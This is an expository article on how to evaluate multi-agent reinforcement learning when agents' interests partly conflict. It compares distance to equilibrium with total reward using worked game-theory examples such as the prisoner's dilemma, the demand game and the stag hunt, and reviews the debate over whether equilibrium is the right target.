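# Evaluating multi-agent reinforcement learning when agents' interests only partly conflict

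## Games with mixed interests, and how reinforcement learning is usually scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something about its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in the same surroundings, where each agent's actions affect the others' observations and rewards. Cars at a junction, bidders in an advertising auction and programs that bargain over a contract all fit this description.

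Researchers compare single-agent learning algorithms mainly by how much reward each collects. This works less well when there are several agents whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. An agent's reward then depends on which other agents it plays with, there is no shared score that all the agents want to raise, and the same game can settle into any of several stable outcomes that favour different players. Evaluation methods for these games range from proofs to live tournaments, and nearly all of them use definitions from game theory and statistics from single-agent research.

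### Markov games

The usual model of a single-agent task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. ("Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action.) Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of a corridor with three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value of a policy from each cell depends only on the corridor and the policy. Always moving right is worth 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the first, and no policy does better.

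A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, changes this model in two places. Each of the $n$ agents picks an action of its own, all at the same moment, so the next state depends on the joint action. And each agent has its own reward function $R_i$. Let $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ be the joint policy, meaning the list of everyone's policies. Starting from state $s$, agent $i$ can then expect

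$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

This is the single-agent formula with a subscript added for the agent. Most of the difficulty arises because there are now $n$ values, each depends on all $n$ policies, and the model has no rule for trading one agent's value against another's.

Games are classified by how the agents' reward functions relate to each other. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, called the team return, as when two movers carry a sofa upstairs and succeed or fail together. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a constant, so interests may partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller haggling over a used car both prefer a sale to no sale but disagree about the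 price. Zero-sum and fully cooperative games are technically special cases of general-sum games, but people usually use the term for games with mixed interests. An observer can still add the buyer's and seller's rewards together and call the result total reward, but neither the buyer nor the seller is trying to maximise it.

### Best responses, regret and equilibrium

The remaining definitions are easiest to see in games with a single state and a single step, which fit into a payoff table. Write $u_i(\pi)$ for agent $i$'s expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everybody else. A best response is a policy that earns agent $i$ the most against a given $\pi_{-i}$. The agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are:

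$$\mathrm{Regret}_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

The sum of all players' regrets is the distance to equilibrium:

$$\mathrm{SumRegret}(\pi) = \sum_i \mathrm{Regret}_i(\pi).$$

*A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) uses the name SumRegret for what much of the literature calls NashConv. SumRegret is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, a set of independently chosen strategies, one for each player, in which every player's regret is zero.

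In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. When both cooperate, either player could gain 2 by defecting, so each has a regret of 2 and the distance to equilibrium is 4. When both defect, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the distance is zero. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, but it leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation, which suggests caution in using distance to equilibrium to score agents.

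Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable choice, so the only equilibrium is for both players to toss their coins. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

A game can have more than one Nash equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers the opera and the second prefers football. If they meet at the opera, the first gets a payoff of 2 and the second gets 1. If they meet at the football, these payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different places, both get 0. Both meetings are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each friend randomises, they miss each other five times out of nine, and each gets an average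 payoff of 2/3. Garrido-Merchán points out that an algorithm reported to have "converged to a Nash equilibrium" in this game could therefore have a payoff as high as 2 or as low as 2/3.

Randomising separately is also a restriction, and dropping it gives a second notion of equilibrium. Imagine a mediator, something like a traffic light, who draws a joint action from a distribution $\sigma$ and tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action $a_i'$ instead of following the mediator:

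$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[u_i(a)\big] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } a_i'.$$

The game of chicken shows how a mediator can raise the players' combined payoff. Two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, they earn 6 each. If only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7. If both go straight, they earn nothing. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest combined payoff, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, and together they earn 9.33 on average. Suppose instead that a mediator tells both to swerve half the time, only the first to go straight a quarter of the time, and only the second to go straight the remaining quarter. If both obey, each earns 5.25 on average, for a total of 10.5. If one driver ignored the mediator while the other obeyed, that driver would average 5.25 by always going straight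 or 5 by always swerving, so neither gains by ignoring it. In a game with many steps, whole policies take the place of these actions.

The condition is weak. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the mediator always tells both players to make the same move, choosing each move a third of the time. Both earn zero, and neither would do better by always playing rock. But a player who is told "rock" knows that the opponent was told the same, and could win with paper. The mediator's scheme still meets the definition, which only covers deviations that players choose before they hear anything.

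Coarse correlated equilibrium is a permissive notion, but it matters because of a result in learning theory. If every player uses a learning rule whose average regret against the best fixed action shrinks to zero, the distribution of their joint actions over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Nash equilibria have no such guarantee outside special classes of games, the best known being two-player zero-sum games.

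### The agent and the algorithm

Research papers compare algorithms, but a match takes place between agents. Li and Wellman make the difference explicit by treating a multi-agent training algorithm as a random procedure $M$ that turns three inputs into a joint policy:

$$\pi = M(G, \Theta, \omega).$$

Here $G$ is the game, usually a simulator, $\Theta$ is the set of hyperparameters (the settings a researcher fixes beforehand, such as the learning rate or network size), and $\omega$ is the seed, the number that fixes the randomness of one training run. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, $G$ might be a Go simulator and the output a policy for white and a policy for black. Anyone who plays against AlphaZero is playing against the policies that a particular run produced, not the algorithm itself.

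A thousand matches against one trained agent therefore give good evidence about that agent but little about what the next training run will produce. Runs can differ widely. Li and Wellman note that in a negotiation game, different seeds of one algorithm may lead to agents with different conventions for making offers. The same distinction matters in single-agent reinforcement learning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, warns that a confidence interval around the mean reflects how well the researcher knows the average, not how much individual agents differ. To describe that spread, it recommends tolerance intervals, which aim to cover a stated share of all runs.

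The boundary between one algorithm and another is also partly a matter of choice. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a very widely used training method, has many implementations. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compares five of them on 56 Atari games, with five trained agents for each combination. In the game Atlantis, the mean score was about 881,000 with one popular code library, 946,000 with another and 2,088,000 with a third. Hyperparameters can affect scores as much. On one task in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, three PPO-based methods earned rewards of 25 to 34. Tightening the limit on how far PPO moves its policy in one update raised their rewards to about 81, above those of a method that had previously outperformed them.

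### Scoring a single agent

In the standard experiment with one agent, the researcher fixes a set of tasks and trains each algorithm on each task several times with different seeds. The researcher then measures the return of the resulting policies (the reward they collect in an episode) and averages over the seeds. For a long time, researchers chose the number of seeds by habit and budget.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that averaging only a few training runs can produce misleading results. They trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). If the groups had been labelled "baseline" and "new method", the difference could have been published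 as an improvement. At the time, it was not unusual for papers to average fewer than five runs or report only the best few.

Their comparison of four algorithms also showed that the ranking depended on the task. The algorithm DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah against 1,255 for its competitor TRPO, while on Hopper, a one-legged robot, DDPG scored 1,632 and TRPO 2,965. So researchers test on many tasks, and then they need some way of combining the results. Raw points will not do: PPO earns around 600 points in the Atari game Amidar and close to a million in Atlantis, and an average of the two is in effect the Atlantis score. The usual remedy is to normalise,

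$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}},$$

so that 0 stands for random play and 1 for a human reference player.

Normalised scores still contain outliers. Suppose eight runs score 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 6.0, where 1 is human level. Their mean is 1.2, which suggests better-than-human performance, although seven of the eight runs scored below 1. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which gives 0.575 here. Agarwal and colleagues argued for this statistic in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), when three to ten runs per task were typical and most papers compared means or medians without any measure of uncertainty. Their main case study used 100 runs per game on an Atari benchmark, and they found that conclusions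 based on means or medians alone often differed from those of a fuller analysis.

They also recommended intervals from the bootstrap, a method that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the existing runs, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the interquartile mean. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The stratified version resamples runs within each task, so every task keeps its weight.

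This has since become normal practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests Atari agents on modified versions of their games, reports interquartile means over all seeds and games with 95 percent stratified bootstrap intervals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends bootstrap intervals, and calls a result from one seed "an anecdote." Experiments have also become larger. *CRAX* uses 20 seeds per method, and the half-width of its 95 percent interval falls from about 90 percent of the mean at two seeds to 40 percent at three and 22 percent at five. On two of its tasks, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at twenty because the first few runs happened to agree.

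How many seeds a claim needs follows from a textbook formula. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two algorithms whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, each algorithm needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where the two $z$ terms are constants set by the tolerated rates of false alarms and of missed effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the reinforcement learning that developers apply to models after their initial training, works this out for a measured $\sigma$ of 0.05. A gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per algorithm and a gain of two points takes about 99, which almost nobody runs.

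However, running more seeds does not settle which summary statistic to use. In *SUN* (2026), a paper on agents that seek out novel situations, one variant of the method ranks second by interquartile mean and fifth by median on the same measure. It collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean excludes those runs. Whether they should be excluded depends on how much an occasional collapse matters. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) finds more generally that which algorithm appears best changes with the metric, the data and the tuning budget.

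### When other learners are part of the environment

The usual way of scoring reinforcement learning assumes that the environment stays the same regardless of which algorithm is being tested. This assumption is so natural that papers rarely state it. HalfCheetah, for example, has the same simulated physics for every algorithm and every seed, so two scores on it are comparable, and an average over seeds estimates something about the algorithm.

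With several agents, the assumption holds in one case, when all but one follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state. The remaining agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because the others' actions can be averaged into the transition probabilities and rewards. The optimal policy in that process is a best response to the other agents' policies. Garrido-Merchán gives formulas for the averaged transitions and rewards, and adds that simultaneous training always violates the condition, because the other agents are also learning and the transitions and rewards change as they learn.

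Freezing all the agents after training gives each one a fixed environment again, but that environment depends on which other agents are in it. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go for the stag together earn 4 each, a hunter who goes for a hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone earns 1. Whether an agent that has learned to hunt stag is better than one that has learned to hunt hare therefore depends on the partner. The stag-hunting agent earns more than the hare-hunting agent with a partner who hunts stag (4 versus 3), but less with a partner who hunts hare (1 versus 3).

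A policy's score can depend heavily on its opponent, even in a zero-sum game. Garrido-Merchán constructs one with two states and two players, fixes a policy for each, and computes that the row player earns 6.71. With optimal play on both sides, the row player would earn 4.74, so the fixed policy looks better than optimal, but only because the column player plays badly. Against a column player who responds as well as possible, the same row policy earns about −1.26. A million matches between the original pair would give a precise estimate of the 6.71, but it would still describe the pair rather than either player alone. The role of the seed also changes. If agents from one run play each other, a new seed replaces both the agent under test and the agents it plays with, which is why Li and Wellman resample combinations of seeds when they bootstrap.

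An evaluation then has to choose between two questions, which Li and Wellman derive from two views of what a training algorithm is for. In the first view, the algorithm is a solver that outputs the whole joint policy, and the question is how closely and how quickly it approaches an equilibrium. In the second, the algorithm produces strategies for one player, and the question is how well they play when the other players come from elsewhere.

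In a two-player zero-sum game, finding an equilibrium goes a long way towards ensuring that an agent does well against unfamiliar opponents. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, and any of them guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. General-sum games don't offer this guarantee. Suppose two friends earn something only if they go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. One training run settles on the opera and another on football. Both runs reach an equilibrium, with zero regret for both players. But if the opera-lover from the first run is paired with the football fan from the second, each goes alone to their favorite place and earns nothing.

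## What can be proved about distance to equilibrium and total reward

In a two-player zero-sum game, a small distance to equilibrium guarantees that each agent will do nearly as well as possible against a worst-case opponent. The proof is a few lines of algebra, each of which relies on one player's gain being the other's loss, so it fails when interests only partly conflict. Total reward is the obvious alternative, but it also has problems.

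### Two-player zero-sum games

Call the players Row and Column, and let $u(x, y)$ be Row's payoff when Row uses policy $x$ and Column uses policy $y$. Column's payoff is $-u(x, y)$, so Row wants $u$ to be large and Column wants it to be small. Suppose that $(x^*, y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium in which Row earns $w$. Neither player can gain by switching, so

$$u(x, y^*) \le w \le u(x^*, y) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

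This guarantees that Row earns at least $w$ by playing $x^*$ and Column loses at most $w$ by playing $y^*$, whatever the other player does.

Now take another equilibrium $(x', y')$, in which Row earns $w'$. Since $x^*$ earns at least $w$ against anything, and $y'$ holds every Row policy to at most $w'$,

$$w \le u(x^*, y') \le w'.$$

The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives $w' \le w$, so $w = w'$. Every equilibrium therefore has the same payoff, called the value of the game and written $v$ below. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that $v$ is the highest payoff Row can guarantee and the lowest payoff to which Column can limit Row. Ganzfried (2026) notes in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each player's worst-case payoff equals that player's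 value.

The equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. By the inequalities above, $u(x^*, y')$ equals $v$. No Row policy earns more than $v$ against $y'$, and no Column policy holds $x^*$ below $v$, so $(x^*, y')$ is an equilibrium too. If two training runs both reach an equilibrium, Row's policy from one and Column's policy from the other therefore also form an equilibrium, with the same payoffs.

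Trained agents only come close to equilibrium, but the argument carries over. Adding the two players' regrets makes $u(x, y)$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{SumRegret}(x, y) = \Big[v - \min_{y'} u(x, y')\Big] + \Big[\max_{x'} u(x', y) - v\Big].$$

Neither bracket can be negative. The bracket with the minimum depends only on Row's policy and measures how far that policy's worst-case reward falls short of the value $v$. The other bracket does the same for Column. So if the distance is 0.1, Row's policy earns at least $v - 0.1$ against any opponent. If two runs have distances $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, pairing Row from one run with Column from the other gives a distance of at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$.

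For example, suppose Row plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each, while Column plays all three equally often. Row earns 0 on average, which is the value of the game, so the average result doesn't reveal the weakness in Row's policy. But Column could win 0.1 per round on average by always playing paper. The distance to equilibrium is 0.1, and all of it comes from Row's policy.

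The guarantee covers only the worst case. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock.

It also depends on there being just two players. The lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) point out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a dummy player with a single strategy and a payoff of minus the other two's combined payoff. Three-player zero-sum games can therefore have all the problems of general-sum games.

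### The demand game

A small bargaining game shows how these properties fail. Two players have 10 units to divide, and each demands 3, 5 or 7 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total 10 or less, each player gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing.

| Player 1's demand | Player 2 demands 3 | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | **3, 7** |
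| 5 | 5, 3 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| 7 | **7, 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The best response to a demand of 3 is 7, to 5 is 5, and to 7 is 3. So the pure equilibria, meaning those without randomisation, are (5,5), (3,7) and (7,3). In four other equilibria, the players randomise.

Player 1 earns 3, 5 or 7 depending on which pure equilibrium the players reach, so the game has no single value. Playing an equilibrium strategy also doesn't guarantee its equilibrium payoff. A player who demands 7 earns 7 if the other player demands 3, and nothing otherwise. The most a player can guarantee is 3, by demanding 3.

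The strategies aren't interchangeable either. Suppose one training run learned (7,3) and another learned (3,7). If player 1 from the (7,3) run meets player 2 from the (3,7) run, both demand 7 and get nothing. If the other two agents meet, both demand 3 and leave 4 units unclaimed. Both runs had a distance to equilibrium of zero, so neither result could be predicted from that measure. This is one reason researchers pair agents from separate runs.

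Away from equilibrium, the distance is also a poor guide to how well the players did, because an outcome that is better for both can be farther from equilibrium. When both demand 7, they get nothing, and each could gain 3 by demanding 3 instead, so the distance is 6. When both demand 3, they each get 3, but each could gain 4 by demanding 7, so the distance is 8.

Averaging equilibrium strategies may also fail to give an equilibrium in general-sum games, because the set of equilibria is not convex, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can mix two equilibrium strategies and still have an equilibrium strategy. But if each player in the demand game averages the strategies from (7,3) and (3,7), both demand 3 half the time and 7 half the time. They reach no deal in a quarter of their games, and either player could do better by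 always demanding 7 if the other didn't change.

Total reward does detect some of these failures. It is 0 when both players demand 7, and it is 6 when both demand 3. It is also low, averaging 6, in the equilibrium where each player demands 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7. The distance to equilibrium is zero there, even though the players fail to reach a deal about a third of the time.

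At all three pure equilibria, the distance to equilibrium is zero and the total reward is 10, so neither metric distinguishes an even split from a lopsided one. The product of the payoffs does, because it is 25 for (5,5) and 21 for the other two. But an evaluator who uses the product adds a judgment that is not part of the game, about how the players should share the gains.

### When the two metrics disagree

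In the prisoner's dilemma, the two metrics rank the outcomes in opposite orders. With the same payoffs as before, the results are:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Distance to equilibrium | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4 | 6 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0, 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

Whether to rank by distance to equilibrium or by total reward depends on who controls the agents. If one operator runs both agents and neither can depart from its program, the operator has little reason to care that each would gain by defecting. If rival owners can retrain their agents, the incentive to defect matters a great deal, and a high total reward in training may not last.

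Economists and computer scientists measure the gap between the two with the price of anarchy, the best possible total reward divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In this prisoner's dilemma, it is 6/2, or 3. Garrido-Merchán warns that such a gap does not necessarily mean training failed. Independent learners that earn less than a central planner could arrange may have learned their equilibrium perfectly, in which case the remedy is to change the rewards rather than the optimiser. Adding options can even make the equilibrium worse. In a road network he works through, adding a free link multiplies the equilibrium travel cost by 4/3, although the best achievable cost stays the same.

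For some games, it is possible to prove that no equilibrium has a very low total. Let $W(s)$ be the total reward at outcome $s$, and assume that it is never negative. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, for some $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu \ge 0$, if every pair of outcomes $s$ and $s'$ satisfies

$$\sum_i u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \ge \lambda W(s') - \mu W(s).$$

The left side adds up what each player would earn by moving alone from $s$ to its part of $s'$. If $s$ is an equilibrium, nobody gains by moving, so the left side is at most $W(s)$. If $s'$ is the outcome with the highest total, rearranging shows that the total at equilibrium is at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times that highest total. The same argument works for coarse correlated equilibria, so the bound also covers the long-run average play of learners whose regret vanishes.

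The demand game is not smooth. When both players demand 7, the total reward is 0, and a player who switches to 5 while the other stays at 7 still gets nothing. With $s' = (5,5)$, the condition becomes $0 \ge 10\lambda$, which no positive $\lambda$ satisfies.

### Adding up different players' payoffs

Total reward assumes that a unit of one player's reward is worth the same as a unit of another's, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't. Multiplying all of player 1's payoffs by 3 doesn't change how player 1 ranks its options. Its regrets triple, but a regret of zero stays zero, so the equilibria don't change.

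Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant can change a ranking by total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has a total of 6, while the outcome in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates has a total of 5. After tripling player 1's payoffs, the totals are 12 and 15. Player 1's exploitation of player 2 now has the highest total, although neither player's incentives have changed. Any factor above 1.5 has this effect.

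Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) argue in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* that the price of anarchy depends on an arbitrary choice of payoff scale. In the standard theory of choice under risk, payoffs represent a player's preferences among gambles, and multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves those preferences unchanged. In the paper's example, tripling one player's payoffs raises the price of anarchy from 1.5 to 1.625 without changing the equilibrium. If the product of payoffs is used instead of the sum, the ratio is 2.25 at either scale, because the factor of 3 cancels.

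The product needs an agreed zero point, however, and Shilov and colleagues measure every payoff as a gain over a fixed baseline. In the demand game, getting nothing is a natural baseline. If someone added 4 to all of player 1's payoffs without raising that player's baseline to match, the products for (5,5), (3,7) and (7,3) would become 45, 49 and 33, and the even split would no longer have the highest product.

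Rescaling one player's payoffs can also change which outcome is closer to equilibrium. Suppose the players' regrets are 2 and 0 at one outcome and 0 and 3 at another. The distances are 2 and 3, but tripling player 1's payoffs makes them 6 and 3. Only a distance of zero means the same thing in all units. Total reward can still be appropriate when the payoffs share a unit, such as money, and the evaluator cares about the sum. But in many simulators, the payoffs are just numbers that a programmer chose.

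### Repeated games and the folk theorem

When the same players meet again and again, the number of equilibria grows enormously. Take the prisoner's dilemma with discount factor $\gamma$, and suppose each player follows a rule known as grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and to defect forever after that. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 per round. One who defects earns 5 once and then 1 per round. Cooperation is a best response if

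$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds whenever $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. Always defecting is still an equilibrium too, and is worth 10 to each player.

An equilibrium can also be lopsided. The players could alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only player 1 defects, with both defecting forever after any departure from this pattern. Player 1 then averages 4 per round and player 2 averages 1.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is an equilibrium, because player 2 would do worse by breaking the pattern.

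The general result is called the folk theorem. In the version in Young (2007), *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, repeated play can sustain virtually any combination of payoffs as an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. Young concludes that a learning algorithm can very easily reach "Nash equilibrium payoffs" if they may come from any equilibrium of the repeated game. A distance of zero in a long game between agents with memory is therefore weak evidence of how well either of them did.

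Measured regret also depends on whether the evaluator lets the opponent respond to a deviation. Two grim-trigger players have no regret over the repeated game, because each would punish the other for defecting. If the evaluator instead holds the opponent's moves fixed, as the usual definition of no-regret learning does, each player appears to lose 2 in every round by cooperating.

### Choosing among equilibria

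Game theorists have tried to narrow the choice among equilibria. The best-known attempt is John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, whose criteria include payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player earns more in it than in any other equilibrium. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. With two players and two options each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would take by being the only one to switch.

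These criteria conflict in the stag hunt, where each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare, and 1 for hunting stag alone. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, but the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 1 and a hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 2, so the products of the two hunters' losses are 1 and 4. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner does so with probability at least 2/3. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, but Harsanyi later abandoned that choice.

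In the demand game, none of the pure equilibria is payoff-dominant, but risk dominance favours the even split. Comparing (5,5) with (7,3) involves only the demands that appear in them. At (5,5), player 1 would lose 5 by demanding 7 and player 2 would lose 2 by demanding 3, so the product of the losses is 10. At (7,3), player 1 would lose 2 and player 2 would lose 3 by demanding 5, so the product is 6. The larger product makes (5,5) risk-dominant over (7,3). Rescaling a player's payoffs multiplies both products by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger.

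Learning algorithms do not necessarily reach the equilibrium a designer would choose. Garrido-Merchán analyses a stag hunt with equilibria worth 4 and 3, using a learning rule in which players usually pick the better action but sometimes make mistakes. As the mistakes become rare, the players end up at the equilibrium worth 3 with probability 0.99995. A larger network or longer training would not help, because this outcome comes from the learning rule itself. It is less clear how far this result extends to other algorithms. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) reports limited understanding of how an algorithm's design affects which equilibrium it reaches.

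### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can be found by solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently. For general-sum games, there is strong evidence that no efficient method exists, even with two players. Finding an equilibrium in these games is complete for the complexity class PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, the solver starts at a given point in an enormous network of paths and must find the end of some path. An end must exist, but nobody knows a way of finding it that is always much faster than following the path step by step.

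Approximate equilibria are also hard to find. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) states that, in two-player games with $n$ actions each, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies from which no player can gain more than $n^{-c}$ by changing strategy alone, for any constant $c > 0$. Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002) that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties, such as a total payoff above a given level. Counting a game's equilibria is also hard.

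Efficient equilibria aren't necessarily easier to find. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) points to games with three or more players whose payoffs always add up to a constant. Every equilibrium in these games is therefore fully efficient, yet computing one is hard.

Young describes a simple rule by which players can find an equilibrium through learning in any finite two-player game, even if a computer cannot calculate one quickly. A player picks a random strategy, tries it for a while, keeps it if the regret is small, and otherwise picks another at random. With suitable settings, the players are near an equilibrium almost all the time. But this is a random search, and the guarantee does not cover how long it will take or which equilibrium it will find.

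In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show that some rules that move the players' strategies smoothly, rather than by random jumps, converge to equilibrium in almost all games. One such rule heads straight for an equilibrium chosen in advance, but computing even one step of it is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that every smooth rule whose steps are easy to compute must fail to converge in some game, unless all PPAD problems are easy.

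Checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. In the simplified three-player poker game that Ganzfried uses as a test case, an earlier exact method solved the four-card version in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the five-card version in eight hours. Checking a proposed solution only requires solving one linear program per player to find that player's best response. In games too large for linear programs, researchers have to estimate the best responses by training more agents.

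### Is equilibrium the right target?

In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) objected to the habit of inventing a learning rule and then proving that it converges to equilibrium. They separated five possible aims of research: computing solutions, describing how people or animals learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, controlling a team, and designing an agent that earns a high reward among other agents. They argued that convergence to equilibrium is not a goal in itself when the aim is a high reward. The article drew a series of replies in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

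One of their examples is a game in which Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for Row whatever Column does. If Row always plays Down, Column learns to play Left, and Row earns 2 and Column 1. If Row always plays Up, Column learns to play Right, and they earn 3 and 2. Row does better by giving up the immediately better move, because Column adapts to how Row plays. But in the one-shot game, the better outcome has a distance to equilibrium of 1, and the worse outcome has a distance of 0.

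They also pointed to rock-paper-scissors tournaments, which they said equilibrium players never win. A lawyer won the 2005 championship in Toronto against 494 other entrants and credited his victory to reading his opponents' minds. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that somebody has to win a tournament, and there is no reason to expect the winner to be playing an equilibrium strategy. They argued that the population as a whole should be compared with an equilibrium, and that showing a mismatch would require a strategy that does better on average against that population. This seems right to me as a criticism of the anecdote, but it doesn't refute the underlying point that a strategy that breaks even against everyone is not the best choice against people who make predictable mistakes.

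Fudenberg and Levine agreed that there had been a "rush to equilibrium", but said that economists use the concept differently, mainly to predict when play will look like an equilibrium, and which one. They added that teaching an opponent, as Row does by playing Up, makes little sense in a large population of strangers who rarely meet twice.

Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, gave equilibrium a stronger defence. In their models, strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. If the population settles at a point and returns to it after small disturbances, that point is a Nash equilibrium. Equilibria are therefore reasonable candidates for the long-run result of learning, but they are not necessarily good results. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, the population ends up defecting.

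Young questioned the alternative because "high reward" has a clear meaning for a single agent in a fixed environment, but in a game an agent can only optimise given what the others do. If everyone does this, the result is some form of Nash equilibrium. Stone (2007), by contrast, objected in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that the whole discussion relied too heavily on game theory. A robot soccer player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes decisions ten times a second, and Stone saw little hope of identifying any equilibrium of such a game with the methods of the time.

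The replies to the critique by Shoham and colleagues give good reasons to use equilibrium for prediction, so Garrido-Merchán (2026) goes too far in writing that the critique "remains unanswered". But the replies give no reason to score an agent in a general-sum game by its distance to equilibrium alone, which is the practice at issue here. Garrido-Merchán advises stating the target and then measuring it. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, likewise asked researchers who design agents to make their requirements clear first.

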